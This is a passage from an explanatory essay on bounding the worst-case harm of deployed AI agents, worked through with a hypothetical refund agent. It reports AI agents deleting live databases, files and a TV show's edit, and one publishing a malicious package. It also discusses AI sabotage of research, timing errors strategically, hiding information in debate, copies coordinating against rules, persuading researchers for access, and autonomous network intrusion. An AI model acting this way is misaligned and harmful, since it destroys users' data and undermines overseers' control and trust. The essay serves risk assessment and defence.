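Railway now delays deletions requested this way by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through its website, so an accidental deletion can be reversed if someone notices within that time. But the retailer's slowest detection test, over a holiday weekend, took 82 hours, so a 48-hour window would have closed before anyone read the alert.

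Keeping every copy with one provider is another risk. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that Google deleted the cloud data of a $124 billion fund. Copies in another region of Google's cloud didn't help, but a backup with a different company did. A note added to the article in 2026 reports that Google took Railway itself offline on May 20 by blocking its account.

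### Partial recoveries

Other victims have recovered less. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's account of losing a personal website's live database in July. Claude Opus 5 had run a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties first, and the agent had given it the live one. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared completely because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated plan. Backups and copies elsewhere restored only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the site and refill it.

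In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so no drill at that point could have restored the edit. The editors could recut the season from the surviving raw footage, but they had to repeat months of work. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. For an estimate of maximum harm, the cause of the mistake matters less than the agent's access to the files and the lack of a working backup.

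By contrast, a law professor whose agent deleted a year of lecture notes got them back from the file-storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

### Reversible, compensable or neither

An action is reversible if people can restore the earlier state. It is compensable if they can't, but can make up for the harm at an acceptable cost. If they can do neither, however soon they notice, the action is irreversible. The same action can belong in any of these classes, depending on its contents and how much time has passed:

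| Action | Reversible | Compensable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | While the retailer is still holding it | After it goes out, if the retailer can afford the loss | If the losses put the retailer out of business |
| Email | Before it leaves the outbox | If it gives a wrong delivery date | If it says a recalled heater is safe and someone gets hurt |
| Leaked data | Before an outsider receives it | If it is a password that the owner changes before anyone uses it | If it is someone's medical history |
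| Published code | Before anyone downloads it | If it has a fault that users can repair | If it has already sent their private data to a thief |

Payments are the easiest to compensate because money can replace what was lost. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this is why banks can hold capital against losses, and that no such reserve can undo a leak. The retailer could pay 1,000 customers for exposing their records, but the number of exposed records would still be 1,000.

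Withdrawing published code protects only people who haven't installed it yet. For example, when PyPI removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published, 15 systems had already run it.

The retailer should classify each action by its worst possible use, as in its action inventory. Sending an email therefore belongs in the last column. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but a rare action can still determine the maximum harm.

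### Reversible execution and where it stops

A system can make more of its actions reversible by saving the state they will change. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) calls this "reversible execution". Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a setting or writes to a database, a separate program takes a snapshot of whatever the action will affect. If a reviewer or an alert later shows that the action was harmful, the program can restore the snapshot. The program runs outside the agent's process, so the agent shouldn't be able to delete the snapshots.

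Restoring a database doesn't recover the sales lost while it was down, and a snapshot can't help if an agent has read private data and passed it on. Fokou's claim that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible" is therefore too strong. The program also has to identify destructive actions before they run. The command in Antipov's case was for comparing databases, so a classifier that relied on its name might not have triggered a snapshot.

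Fokou acknowledges a larger limit, which is that the method works only on systems the operator controls. It may not be able to reverse a sent email, a published message or a request to another company's service. PocketOS's database was on Railway's servers, so a program that saved only PocketOS's local files would not have saved the database. Fokou recommends requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action on an outside system.

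Fokou's main test also measured prevention rather than recovery. The system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks under its default settings, but this result doesn't show how long restoration takes or how often it succeeds, so the retailer would still need to run its own drills.

### Why detection and reversal cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove that for some irreversible harms, no amount of detection or reversal is enough. They divide financial loss into a recoverable part, which these measures can shrink towards zero, and an irreversible part, which only prevention can reduce. They then look at the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions. Let p be the probability of an irreversible loss in a session, and θ the smallest such loss. Without prevention:

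average loss in the worst 1% of sessions ≥ θ × min(1, p ÷ 0.01)

In their illustrative example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%. Irreversible losses therefore make up about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss in that group is at least 59% of $50,000, or nearly $30,000. The company in the example will accept only $2,500, so it can tell that its design is inadequate without testing any combination of monitoring and backups. In the simulation, the average was about $148,000 because many of the irreversible losses were well above the minimum.

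The finding that more review doesn't help follows mostly from the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. Nagaraj and Lee say that this assumption is a claim about how a particular system is built, which its operator has to defend, and not a universal law. It is true of a reviewer who reads the logs afterwards. For PocketOS, it was true of anyone who could have responded only after the request reached Railway.

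The assumption changes if software holds each request until a person approves it, because the reviewer can then stop the act. If reviewers block a fraction q of irreversible acts, the lower bound falls to 1 − q times its earlier value, so review can partly replace other kinds of prevention. Reviewers would have to block about 98% of these acts to reduce the simulated $148,000 to $2,500. In another of the paper's simulations, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, and they examine a smaller share when many need attention at once. Fokou's system limits the number of approval requests to avoid overloading reviewers, and it rejects any request that nobody answers within five minutes.

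Even when approval stops 98% of harmful actions, it lowers the average harm far more than the maximum. One in 50 still gets through and does as much harm as it would have without review. If the operator can't accept a harm even once, Nagaraj and Lee recommend withholding the permission or sending the action through a separate route, outside the agent's control, with its own authorization. The retailer can start by removing the account's permission to delete the order database, since the agent never needed that permission to pay refunds.

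## Calculating the harm ceiling

The retailer can now calculate a harm ceiling in one of two ways. It can multiply the damage per action by the number of actions the agent can take before containment, or it can count the bad actions a catastrophe would need and ask whether the agent could take that many. The first method works when harm adds up one action at a time and each action has a known maximum cost, as refunds do. The second suits work such as research, where the harm from one false result is hard to put a figure on, but several together might lead a company to release a dangerous system.

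### Multiplying damage by actions

Suppose the retailer now keeps staff on call over holidays. In 20 new planted tests, they always recognize the problem within six hours, and in 20 drills they always revoke the agent's access within another hour. The payment software accepts at most 120 refunds an hour, each for at most $500, so:

k = 120 × (6 + 1) = 840 refunds

harm ceiling = 840 × $500 = $420,000

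That is more than eight times the $50,000 the retailer is willing to lose. The daily cap cuts the ceiling to $20,000, or to $40,000 if the cap resets at midnight and the seven hours fall on two days. The retailer therefore applies the cap to any 24-hour period, which keeps the ceiling at $20,000.

The calculation differs for customer records. Suppose the retailer discovers that the agent can use a customer database export function that sends all 200,000 records to any address in one action. The ceiling is then 200,000 records whether detection takes six hours or six seconds, because the first harmful action can expose every record.

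The retailer therefore removes the export function and lets the agent open only one record for each refund it makes. The ceiling falls to 840 records, the most the agent can open in seven hours. This limit covers every channel the records could leave by, including any the retailer hasn't thought of. The ceiling holds only if the agent has kept no copies of records it opened earlier. An agent with a permanent notebook could have spent months copying records into it before sending any out.

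The daily cap on refunds doesn't lower the ceiling of 840 records, because the agent could make 840 small refunds. At $23.80 each, they would total $19,992, so the agent could reach the ceiling on records and come within $8 of the ceiling on money in the same seven hours.

Emails need another limit. If the agent can send one email per refund, it can mislead 840 customers, but the retailer's threshold is 20. The retailer therefore lets the agent send any number of standard messages whose wording staff have checked, but at most 20 messages of its own in any 24 hours.

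| Harm | Ceiling at first | Ceiling with the new limits | Retailer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $420,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Records disclosed | 200,000 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Customers injured or defrauded | 840 | 20 | 20 |

The retailer's fourth threshold, for actions that stop staff from seeing or halting the agent, is zero. Multiplication isn't useful here, because even one such action is too many and would also invalidate the seven-hour figure. The retailer has to rely on its permission checks to show that the agent can't delete logs or create logins.

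### Which input matters most

The simplest way to find out is to halve each input in turn and recalculate:

| Change | Money, without a daily cap | Money, with the cap | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $420,000 | $20,000 | 840 |
| Largest refund falls to $250 | $210,000 | $20,000 | 840 |
| Hourly limit falls to 60 refunds | $210,000 | $20,000 | 420 |
| Detection takes 3 hours | $240,000 | $20,000 | 480 |
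| Containment takes 30 minutes | $390,000 | $20,000 | 780 |
| Daily cap falls to $10,000 | Not applicable | $10,000 | 840 |

With the cap in place, nothing else in the table affects the ceiling on money. The agent can reach the cap in 20 minutes, so faster detection would help only if staff could recognize the problem and stop the agent sooner than that. For records, the hourly limit matters most, and detection matters more than containment because it takes up six of the seven hours. A retailer that can make only one improvement should probably lower the hourly limit, which it can do in the settings, rather than pay for more night staff.

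Before the retailer removed the export function, halving any of these inputs would have left the ceiling at 200,000 records. It therefore makes sense to look for single actions that exceed a threshold on their own before examining rates and delays.

### Carrying uncertainty through

Some of these inputs are settings and others are measurements. The retailer can check the $20,000 cap by trying to exceed it. The seven hours are less certain because they come from the slowest of 20 tests and the slowest of 20 drills. With only 20 trials of each, up to 14% of real cases could take longer than the slowest trial, at 95% confidence.

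Adding these percentages gives a cautious estimate that up to 28% of incidents could exceed at least one of the two time limits. Confidence in this estimate falls to 90% because either percentage could be wrong. The sum is valid even if the delays are related, whereas multiplying the probabilities would require the delays to be independent, and they may well not be. For example, if detection and containment each run late in 5% of incidents, both would be late in only 0.25% if the delays were independent. If public holidays caused all the delays, both could be late in the full 5%.

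The retailer should also work out what happens when an input is wrong. If detection took 82 hours, as it did over the earlier holiday weekend, the agent would have 83 hours in total and could open 9,960 records, nearly ten times the threshold.

One way to avoid depending on the tests is to make the agent's access expire every eight hours unless a staff member has reviewed its recent actions and renewed it. The agent could then open at most 960 records between reviews, even if every alert failed. That is still below 1,000, but the total could exceed 1,000 if a reviewer misses a leak and renews the access for another eight hours.

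To calculate a ceiling, the retailer should use the highest plausible value of every input at once. It could instead draw many random combinations of inputs and report the level of harm that only 1% of them exceed. This figure is lower and often more realistic, but it is not a maximum, and it depends on how the inputs vary together.

Either way, the result needs a statement of confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that developers often present safety claims as true or false when the evidence doesn't allow it. The retailer could write that the agent can disclose at most 840 records if staff stop it within seven hours, and that the retailer's tests support this time limit for at least 72% of incidents. This is a much weaker claim than "at most 840 records", but it shows that the retailer needs more tests.

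### Counting the bad actions a catastrophe needs

Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. At $500 a refund, the refund agent would have to issue 100 bad refunds to reach the $50,000 threshold, so Z is 100. The payment software stops the agent after 40 refunds, so the retailer can rule out reaching the threshold without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. With the export function, Z for records was 1.

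Harm is harder to bound when the agent can take more than Z actions before anyone corrects it, because the developer then has to argue that few enough of those actions will be bad. That argument requires an estimate of the agent's error rate.

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at AISI sketched such an argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They wrote it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They wanted to find out which parts of the argument were missing. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques.

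The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, doing work that would take a person one to two weeks. It can use the data center's computers freely. At the end it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. A second copy of the system advises staff but can't run code, and it would need its own safety case.

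The developers train the system through debate, in which copies of the model argue about whether an answer is correct and the training rewards the winner. Four claims then have to hold:

1. Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can.
2. A system that debates this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction below ε.
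4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The fourth claim concerns the harm ceiling. The agent could cause harm by escaping from the data center, hiding malicious code in its output, or sabotaging the research. Buhl and colleagues analyze only sabotage, such as faking data, designing misleading experiments, or putting false claims in the final paper. They argue that successful sabotage needs at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with error rate ε won't take that many in one run. The developers can raise Z by checking the final paper in several more debates and using it only if it passes all of them.

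Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the training will miss or how much harm those errors would do. So they assume that every error is as harmful as possible, as if a fully competent saboteur had chosen it. The retailer made the same assumption when it treated every refund as a $500 loss.

### A worked example

Buhl and colleagues leave Z and ε as symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, its error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage needs five bad actions. The average number of errors per run, m, is 1,000 × 0.001, or one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least Z errors is approximately:

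1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(Z−1)/(Z−1)!)

With m = 1 and Z = 5, this is 1 − 0.3679 × 2.7083, or about 0.37%.

Whether 0.37% is low enough depends on how often the company runs the agent. Over 100 runs, the chance that at least one contains at least five errors is roughly 30%. Showing that the *expected* number of errors is below Z, as the sketch proposes, is not enough. The expected number here is one, well below five, yet about one run in 270 has at least five errors.

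The result is very sensitive to both inputs. If the error rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the chance per run rises from 0.37% to 5.3%. If the rate stays at 0.1% but three bad actions are enough, the chance rises to 8%. A company would therefore need to know both numbers quite precisely. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that the error rate is at most 0.1%, it would need 2,995 correct actions in a row and judges who could recognize every error. Buhl and colleagues hope to get the error rate from a proof about the training method instead, partly because people can't reliably check the work of a system that is better at research than they are.

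The company also has to decide what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues leave open. An agent that gets 0.1% of its steps wrong will make at least one error in about 4.9% of 50-step experiments. The company has to use the same unit for ε and Z, or it can't meaningfully compare them.

### When the errors come together

An error rate is an average, so it doesn't determine how errors are distributed across runs. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, a rate of 0.1% permits 100 errors. The calculation above assumes that these are scattered at random, but a system that chose when to err could put all 100 in one run, or put five in each of 20 runs, which is enough to sabotage all 20. With an average of one error per run, at most one run in five can contain five or more errors. The chance of sabotage in a given run could therefore be as high as 20%, compared with 0.37% if errors are independent.

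This is the main weakness of the argument, in my reading of its logic a mismatch between two assumptions.

The argument assumes that each error is as harmful as a perfect saboteur could make it, but that errors happen at random times. A real saboteur would also choose when to make them.

The system wouldn't need any memory or contact between runs to do this. It could work honestly on most questions and make errors only when a question concerned, say, software for monitoring AI systems. If one question in 100 concerned such software, the system's average error rate would still be 0.1%. Continued training might not correct it in time, since the run could end before the next round. Training also can't remove errors that the debates fail to catch.

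A guarantee for each run would solve the problem. If at most 0.1% of the actions in *every* run were bad, no run could contain more than one bad action. Even if debate training works as its designers hope, it limits only the average share of bad actions across runs.

Errors can also cluster without anyone intending it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models' answers to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. When the same model answered twice, its two sets of errors had a correlation of about 0.9 in three datasets and 0.73 in a fourth. Almost no correlation remained after subtracting the average error on each question, so each model kept getting the same questions wrong in the same direction, while its remaining errors were independent. These were small models doing short tasks, so the figures may not carry over to research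 agents. But if a research agent did behave this way, a run on a subject it misunderstood could contain dozens of errors while most other runs contained none.

One error can also lead to another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context, and that telling them to check their work didn't fully fix this. Showing them only their most recent steps helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before each answer, so it may matter less for current agents than shared misunderstandings.

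The same problem affects the final check. Suppose one debate misses a false paper 10% of the time. Five independent debates would all miss it once in 100,000 times, but if the debaters and judges share a blind spot, five debates may be no better than one. Using a different model as the checker should help, though perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

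Three of the sketch's four authors later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses this difficulty. In its example, a company has ten AI-written papers, each suggesting that the company's next model is safe. If all ten depend on one mistaken assumption, treating them as independent makes the company far too confident, even if no paper overstates its own evidence. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing debate methods have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

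### The authors' own doubts

Buhl and colleagues list several ways their argument could fail, including that the system improves. Training continues while the agent is in use, so the agent may come to need only three bad actions to cause harm that once took five. In the worked example, that change alone would raise the chance of sabotage from 0.37% to 8% per run. A company would have to re-estimate Z as the system improved, and use the lowest value it expected Z to reach before the next estimate.

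Another doubt concerns **subtle sabotage over a long period**. The agent could write papers that contain nothing false but always leave out an important line of research. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), one of the sketch's authors, describes a model whose answers all look reasonable but steadily steer its users in one direction. Counting errors wouldn't detect this, because none of the answers is an error. Pfau's tentative remedy is to train the model to choose almost at random among equally good answers, so that it can't use the choice for its own purposes.

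Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically how this could happen within a debate. A debater can shade each claim so slightly that it still wins, and use the shading to pass on information about something else. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure information rather than damage, so the result doesn't show how harmful this would be. They also propose checking for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which reduces the opportunity without removing it.

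A second version of the sketch's argument makes the cost of persistent small errors easier to see. Instead of asking whether a catastrophe occurs, it puts a limit on the total shortfall compared with a well-behaved system:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term is Christiano's. The second adds the damage from errors that training never removes, where ε′ is the error rate that debate training achieves and T is the number of decisions. This term grows in proportion to T, so it eventually exceeds the first. For the refund agent, ρ is $500, and the agent makes 480 refunds a day with an error rate of 0.1%. Ignoring the constant factor that the O leaves out, the second term comes to $87,600 a year, or about $1,680 a week, which is too little to worry the retailer in any single week.

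The argument also requires each run to be separate from the others, and Buhl and colleagues worry about **coordination across resets**. If errors in one run can build on errors in an earlier one, the limit of Z applies to all the runs together, so 100 runs with one error each count as 100 errors toward it. The agent might interfere with the reset and leave something behind, or copies of the same model might arrive at the same plan without communicating because they reason in the same way.

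In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested what copies of a model can do with very little contact. Each copy took a quiz for which it had only some of the answers. The copies could write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's answer only by guessing the page's exact title. The rules forbade sharing. Averaged over five models, copies found and used a forbidden answer in 17% of opportunities in groups of two, and in 56% in groups of 128. In the largest groups, the rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 93%. In a separate test with 16 copies, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule, although its copies coordinated in 55% of opportunities when no rule forbade it.

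These copies had a wiki, and a properly reset data center should contain nothing comparable, so the experiment is better evidence about an incomplete reset. In that case, a single leftover file might be enough. But resetting the machines doesn't undo what the model has learned, which may be how OpenAI's agents rebuilt their erased message board. The system in the sketch also keeps learning from run to run.

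The last doubt is whether the company will keep to the arrangement. The paper suggests regular checks by outsiders. When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, a commenter predicted that the system would talk someone into letting it out. One author agreed that the low-stakes claim was "the weakest part" of the sketch and that the sketch had underemphasized this possibility. The author called that part a stopgap, since the team eventually wanted to deal with high-stakes settings. But the author was more hopeful than the commenter that other safeguards could protect the arrangement for a useful period.

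### Criticism from safety engineers

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and some specialists from that tradition think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York make this criticism of the whole literature on safety cases for AI alignment, including earlier work from AISI.

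Their main objection is that this literature concentrates on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. In other industries, work on a safety case starts with design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they pass tests. A developer should first list the hazards, then remove those it can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. Without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

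The objection applies only partly to the debate sketch. The sketch's central evidence is about how the developers train the system, and that training continues throughout deployment. The sketch provides much less evidence about earlier choices, such as whether to build a system with these abilities at all, or about the organization that would have to run the data center properly for years.

British safety regulation also requires companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A harm ceiling below a threshold doesn't satisfy this by itself. The refund agent's $20,000 ceiling is well within the retailer's limit of $50,000, but the agent pays out only about $14,400 on an ordinary day. If the retailer could lower the cap to $17,000 and seldom inconvenience a customer, it should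 do so under the York approach. Similarly, if an AI company's agent needed five bad actions to sabotage a project, the company shouldn't settle for limiting it to four if a lower limit is reasonably practicable.

Some definitions of catastrophe start at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under these definitions, a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. Z has the same drawback because it counts the steps to one unacceptable outcome and ignores any lesser harm. The retailer's separate thresholds for money, records and people reduce this problem but don't remove it.

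AISI doesn't appear to have replied directly. Buhl and colleagues partly answer in the sketch itself, which they present as a way to organize research, not as grounds for approving a real system. The York researchers don't reject safety cases for AI. They outline their own, covering AI systems that deceive their developers or help people make weapons, with separate evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. They don't calculate a harm ceiling either, and they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for systems this unpredictable.

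## Why the ceiling is hard to establish for open-ended systems

The retailer could calculate a ceiling because its refund agent does only a few things, each with a known limit. Suppose the retailer now wants the agent to write its own replies to every customer and to write and run short programs that look for patterns in returned goods. The agent would then be an open-ended system, one whose possible actions nobody can list in advance.

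### Actions that nobody can list

A 2,000-byte email can take more than 10^4,816 forms. Most are gibberish, and staff could sort the rest into kinds, such as apologies and messages about delivery dates, but the most harmful email of each kind may be one that nobody thought of. The worst case is even harder to find for programs, because "run a program" is a single line in the action inventory but covers anything that the computer, its accounts and its network connections allow.

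The best reply is to restrict what the system can send out. The retailer has already done this by letting the agent send any number of standard messages but only 20 of its own a day. If there are 30 standard messages, each choice of message conveys at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information. An agent that sent 840 of them to accomplices in seven hours, using its choices as a code, could pass on about 515 bytes, enough for five customer records. It could fit 16,800 records in 840 emails of its own, far more records than it can open. The limit of five records holds for any code the agent invents, but it doesn't cover signals sent through the timing of messages or the choice of recipient.

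These safety restrictions make the agent less useful to the retailer. If the standard messages suit 85% of the 480 customers it deals with each day, 72 need something else. The agent can write to 20 of them, which leaves 52 for staff. At six minutes each, those customers take more than five hours of staff time a day.

Buhl and colleagues restrict their research agent in a similar way, by keeping it in an offline data center and letting out only a paper. They also limit developers to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding questions that involve value judgments, partly because people's answers to the permitted questions should be less systematically biased. A company that accepted this limit couldn't ask the system whether a risk was worth taking. The agent's paper is still free text, so the restriction reduces the number of channels without making it easier to list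 what the remaining one could contain.

### Harm that travels through people and programs

The retailer's ceiling of 20 misled customers depends on each email harming only its recipient. If a customer forwards a false assurance about a recalled heater to 300 neighbors, one email can endanger 301 people.

A simple model shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose each person who believes a false message convinces r others on average. One message then misleads, on average:

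1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r) people, if r is less than 1

With r at 0.5 the total is two people, and with r at 0.9 it is ten. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the average is bounded only by how many people the message could reach. Even when r is 0.5, a message can by chance reach many more people than the average.

Software agents can also mislead one another. Nagaraj and Lee model a group of agents in which a fault spreads through technical links and through persuasion, when a compromised agent gives the others a plausible pretext. They find that cutting the technical links does not cap the outbreak if persuasion alone can sustain it. For instance, if each compromised agent compromises 0.6 others through technical links and 1.1 through persuasion, cutting every technical link still leaves r, the number of others each agent compromises, at 1.1, which is enough for the fault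 to keep spreading.

Limiting what recipients can do in response to a message is easier than limiting how convincing the message is. The retailer's clerk could once send a customer $3,000 because the agent left a note asking for it. Suppose the bank software now caps all transfers made at the agent's request at $1,000 in any 24 hours. Even the most persuasive note can then cost the retailer at most $1,000 in that period, and the retailer's ceiling for money rises from $20,000 to $21,000. Programs that read the agent's messages need similar limits.

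This works only for recipients the retailer controls. The retailer can't stop customers from forwarding an email, so it would have to keep the agent from writing about product safety at all, which again makes the agent less useful.

The advice-only copy of the system in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows this problem more clearly, because it affects the world only by talking to researchers. They say its safety case should cover the risks that it persuades or blackmails researchers, for example to get more access, that it gives misleading advice, and that people lose skills by relying on it too much. A company could require several people to approve any increase in access, so that persuading one researcher wouldn't be enough. It is much harder to think of a rule that would limit the damage from bad advice about which experiments to run.

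### Systems more capable than their assessors

Someone has to think of the worst action before they can estimate how much harm it would cause. The retailer's staff found the voucher email by reading the settings of one tool. They might miss an attack that combines three software flaws, but a more capable system might find it.

AI developers can't always put an upper limit on what their own models can do, even with access to the models and test results. Before releasing a model called Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

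The assessor can avoid imagining the attack by assuming the worst outcome for every resource the system can reach. For example, a retailer's agent might run programs on an office computer whose network connects to bank accounts holding $3 million and to all 200,000 customer records. The retailer would then count all the money and records as lost.

A ceiling of $3 million and 200,000 records may be correct, but it is of little use for choosing between designs, because the retailer would get the same figures for a carefully monitored agent as for a careless one, and both would fail its thresholds. To make the worst case acceptable, the retailer has to reduce what the agent can reach. It could run the programs on a separate computer with no network connection, holding only a copy of the returns data with the customers' names removed. The worst case would then be the loss of a computer and some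 statistics, plus whatever harm could follow from the results that staff take from the computer.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that the worst-case assumption may be too pessimistic, because people may be better at noticing severe errors than trivial ones, so the errors they miss could be mostly harmless. That would help with an estimate of expected harm, but it wouldn't lower the ceiling, because a system choosing its errors could look for severe ones that people miss. Buhl and colleagues also say that the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, which might raise the stakes of their own later actions or interfere with attempts to correct them.

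### A boundary that held last year

Assuming the worst about everything a system can reach works only if the assessor knows what it can reach, and more capable systems can reach more. In 2026, models needed little skill to go out of scope. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models that reached real systems during tests that summer used basic means, such as exposed credentials. A December result from AISI concerns a much better defended boundary.

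AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest simulated company network AISI has built, with stronger security than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

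*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company might be:

- AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
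- One built-in Windows defense was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had one narrow goal. But the network lacked the forgotten old equipment that can make a real one easier to enter, and AISI said that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results.

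The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would defeat an alert security team, but it does show that a test of one model can reveal little about the next. Suppose a company had tested such a network with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model had failed all 12 attempts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 22% per attempt, and only for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts put its rate on the same network at 78% or more.

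The change was also fast. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended network from start to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would increase by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

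The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Martin reported that, as of September, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in real attacks.

One precaution is to give every ceiling an expiry date, because even a time limit can become outdated. A 24-hour limit on AISI's runs would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs but at most half of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

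A better precaution is to rely on barriers that work regardless of the attacker's skill. Nagaraj and Lee model attackers and defenders whose abilities both grow. In their model, deleting a dangerous capability from the system protects against attackers of every future ability level. Measures that only weaken an attack have to strengthen as fast as attackers improve, and detection has to be improved each time attackers do. The retailer's removal of the customer export function counts as such a deletion only if the agent can't restore the function. An agent that could break into the database server could write its own export function, so records that must not be lost should be kept on a machine that the agent has no connection to.

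### Losses larger than any on record

A retailer that couldn't work out its maximum loss might look instead at the largest loss similar companies have suffered. This can be badly misleading when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Suppose every AI incident costs at least $1,000, and the chance that one costs more than x dollars is 1,000 ÷ x, up to a true maximum of $100 million. One in ten incidents then costs more than $10,000, and one in 100 costs more than $100,000. After 100 incidents, there is an even chance that the largest loss so far is below about $145,000, roughly 1/690 of the maximum. A 95% chance of seeing at least one loss above $10 million requires about 30,000 incidents.

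The largest recorded loss is also a poor guide to the near future. There is about a 50% chance that the next 100 incidents will include a larger loss, and about a 9% chance that they will include one at least ten times the current record.

Other kinds of losses become rare quickly as they get larger. If half of incidents cost more than $1,000, a quarter more than $2,000, an eighth more than $3,000, and so on, the largest of 100 would typically be about $7,200. A loss ten times that record would be practically impossible in the next 100 incidents. A company with records of a few dozen small incidents may be unable to tell which kind of losses it faces.

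In the heavy-tailed example, even the average cost of an incident depends on the maximum, which nobody has seen. The average is about $7,900 if no incident can cost more than $1 million, and about $12,500 if the maximum is $100 million, although only one incident in 1,000 costs more than $1 million in the second case.

The numbers here are invented, and the true distribution of losses from AI agents is unknown. A surviving retailer's records also can't include a loss that put it out of business, and most of those records come from agents less capable than the one it is about to deploy.

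The remedy is to take the maximum from a limit on the system and use past losses only to estimate the average. The $20,000 cap on refunds cuts off the distribution at $20,000, whatever shape it would otherwise have. In a continuous-time version of their model, Nagaraj and Lee find that the worst-case problem has a finite answer only because prevention cuts off the largest sudden losses. If a kind of harm has no such limit, the retailer should say it has no ceiling for that harm instead of reporting the largest loss so far.

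### Choosing at random from a trusted baseline

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit harm without listing actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which Taylor called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a baseline that people trust, such as the replies a careful clerk might write, and picks at random from the top fraction q of them, ranked by some score.

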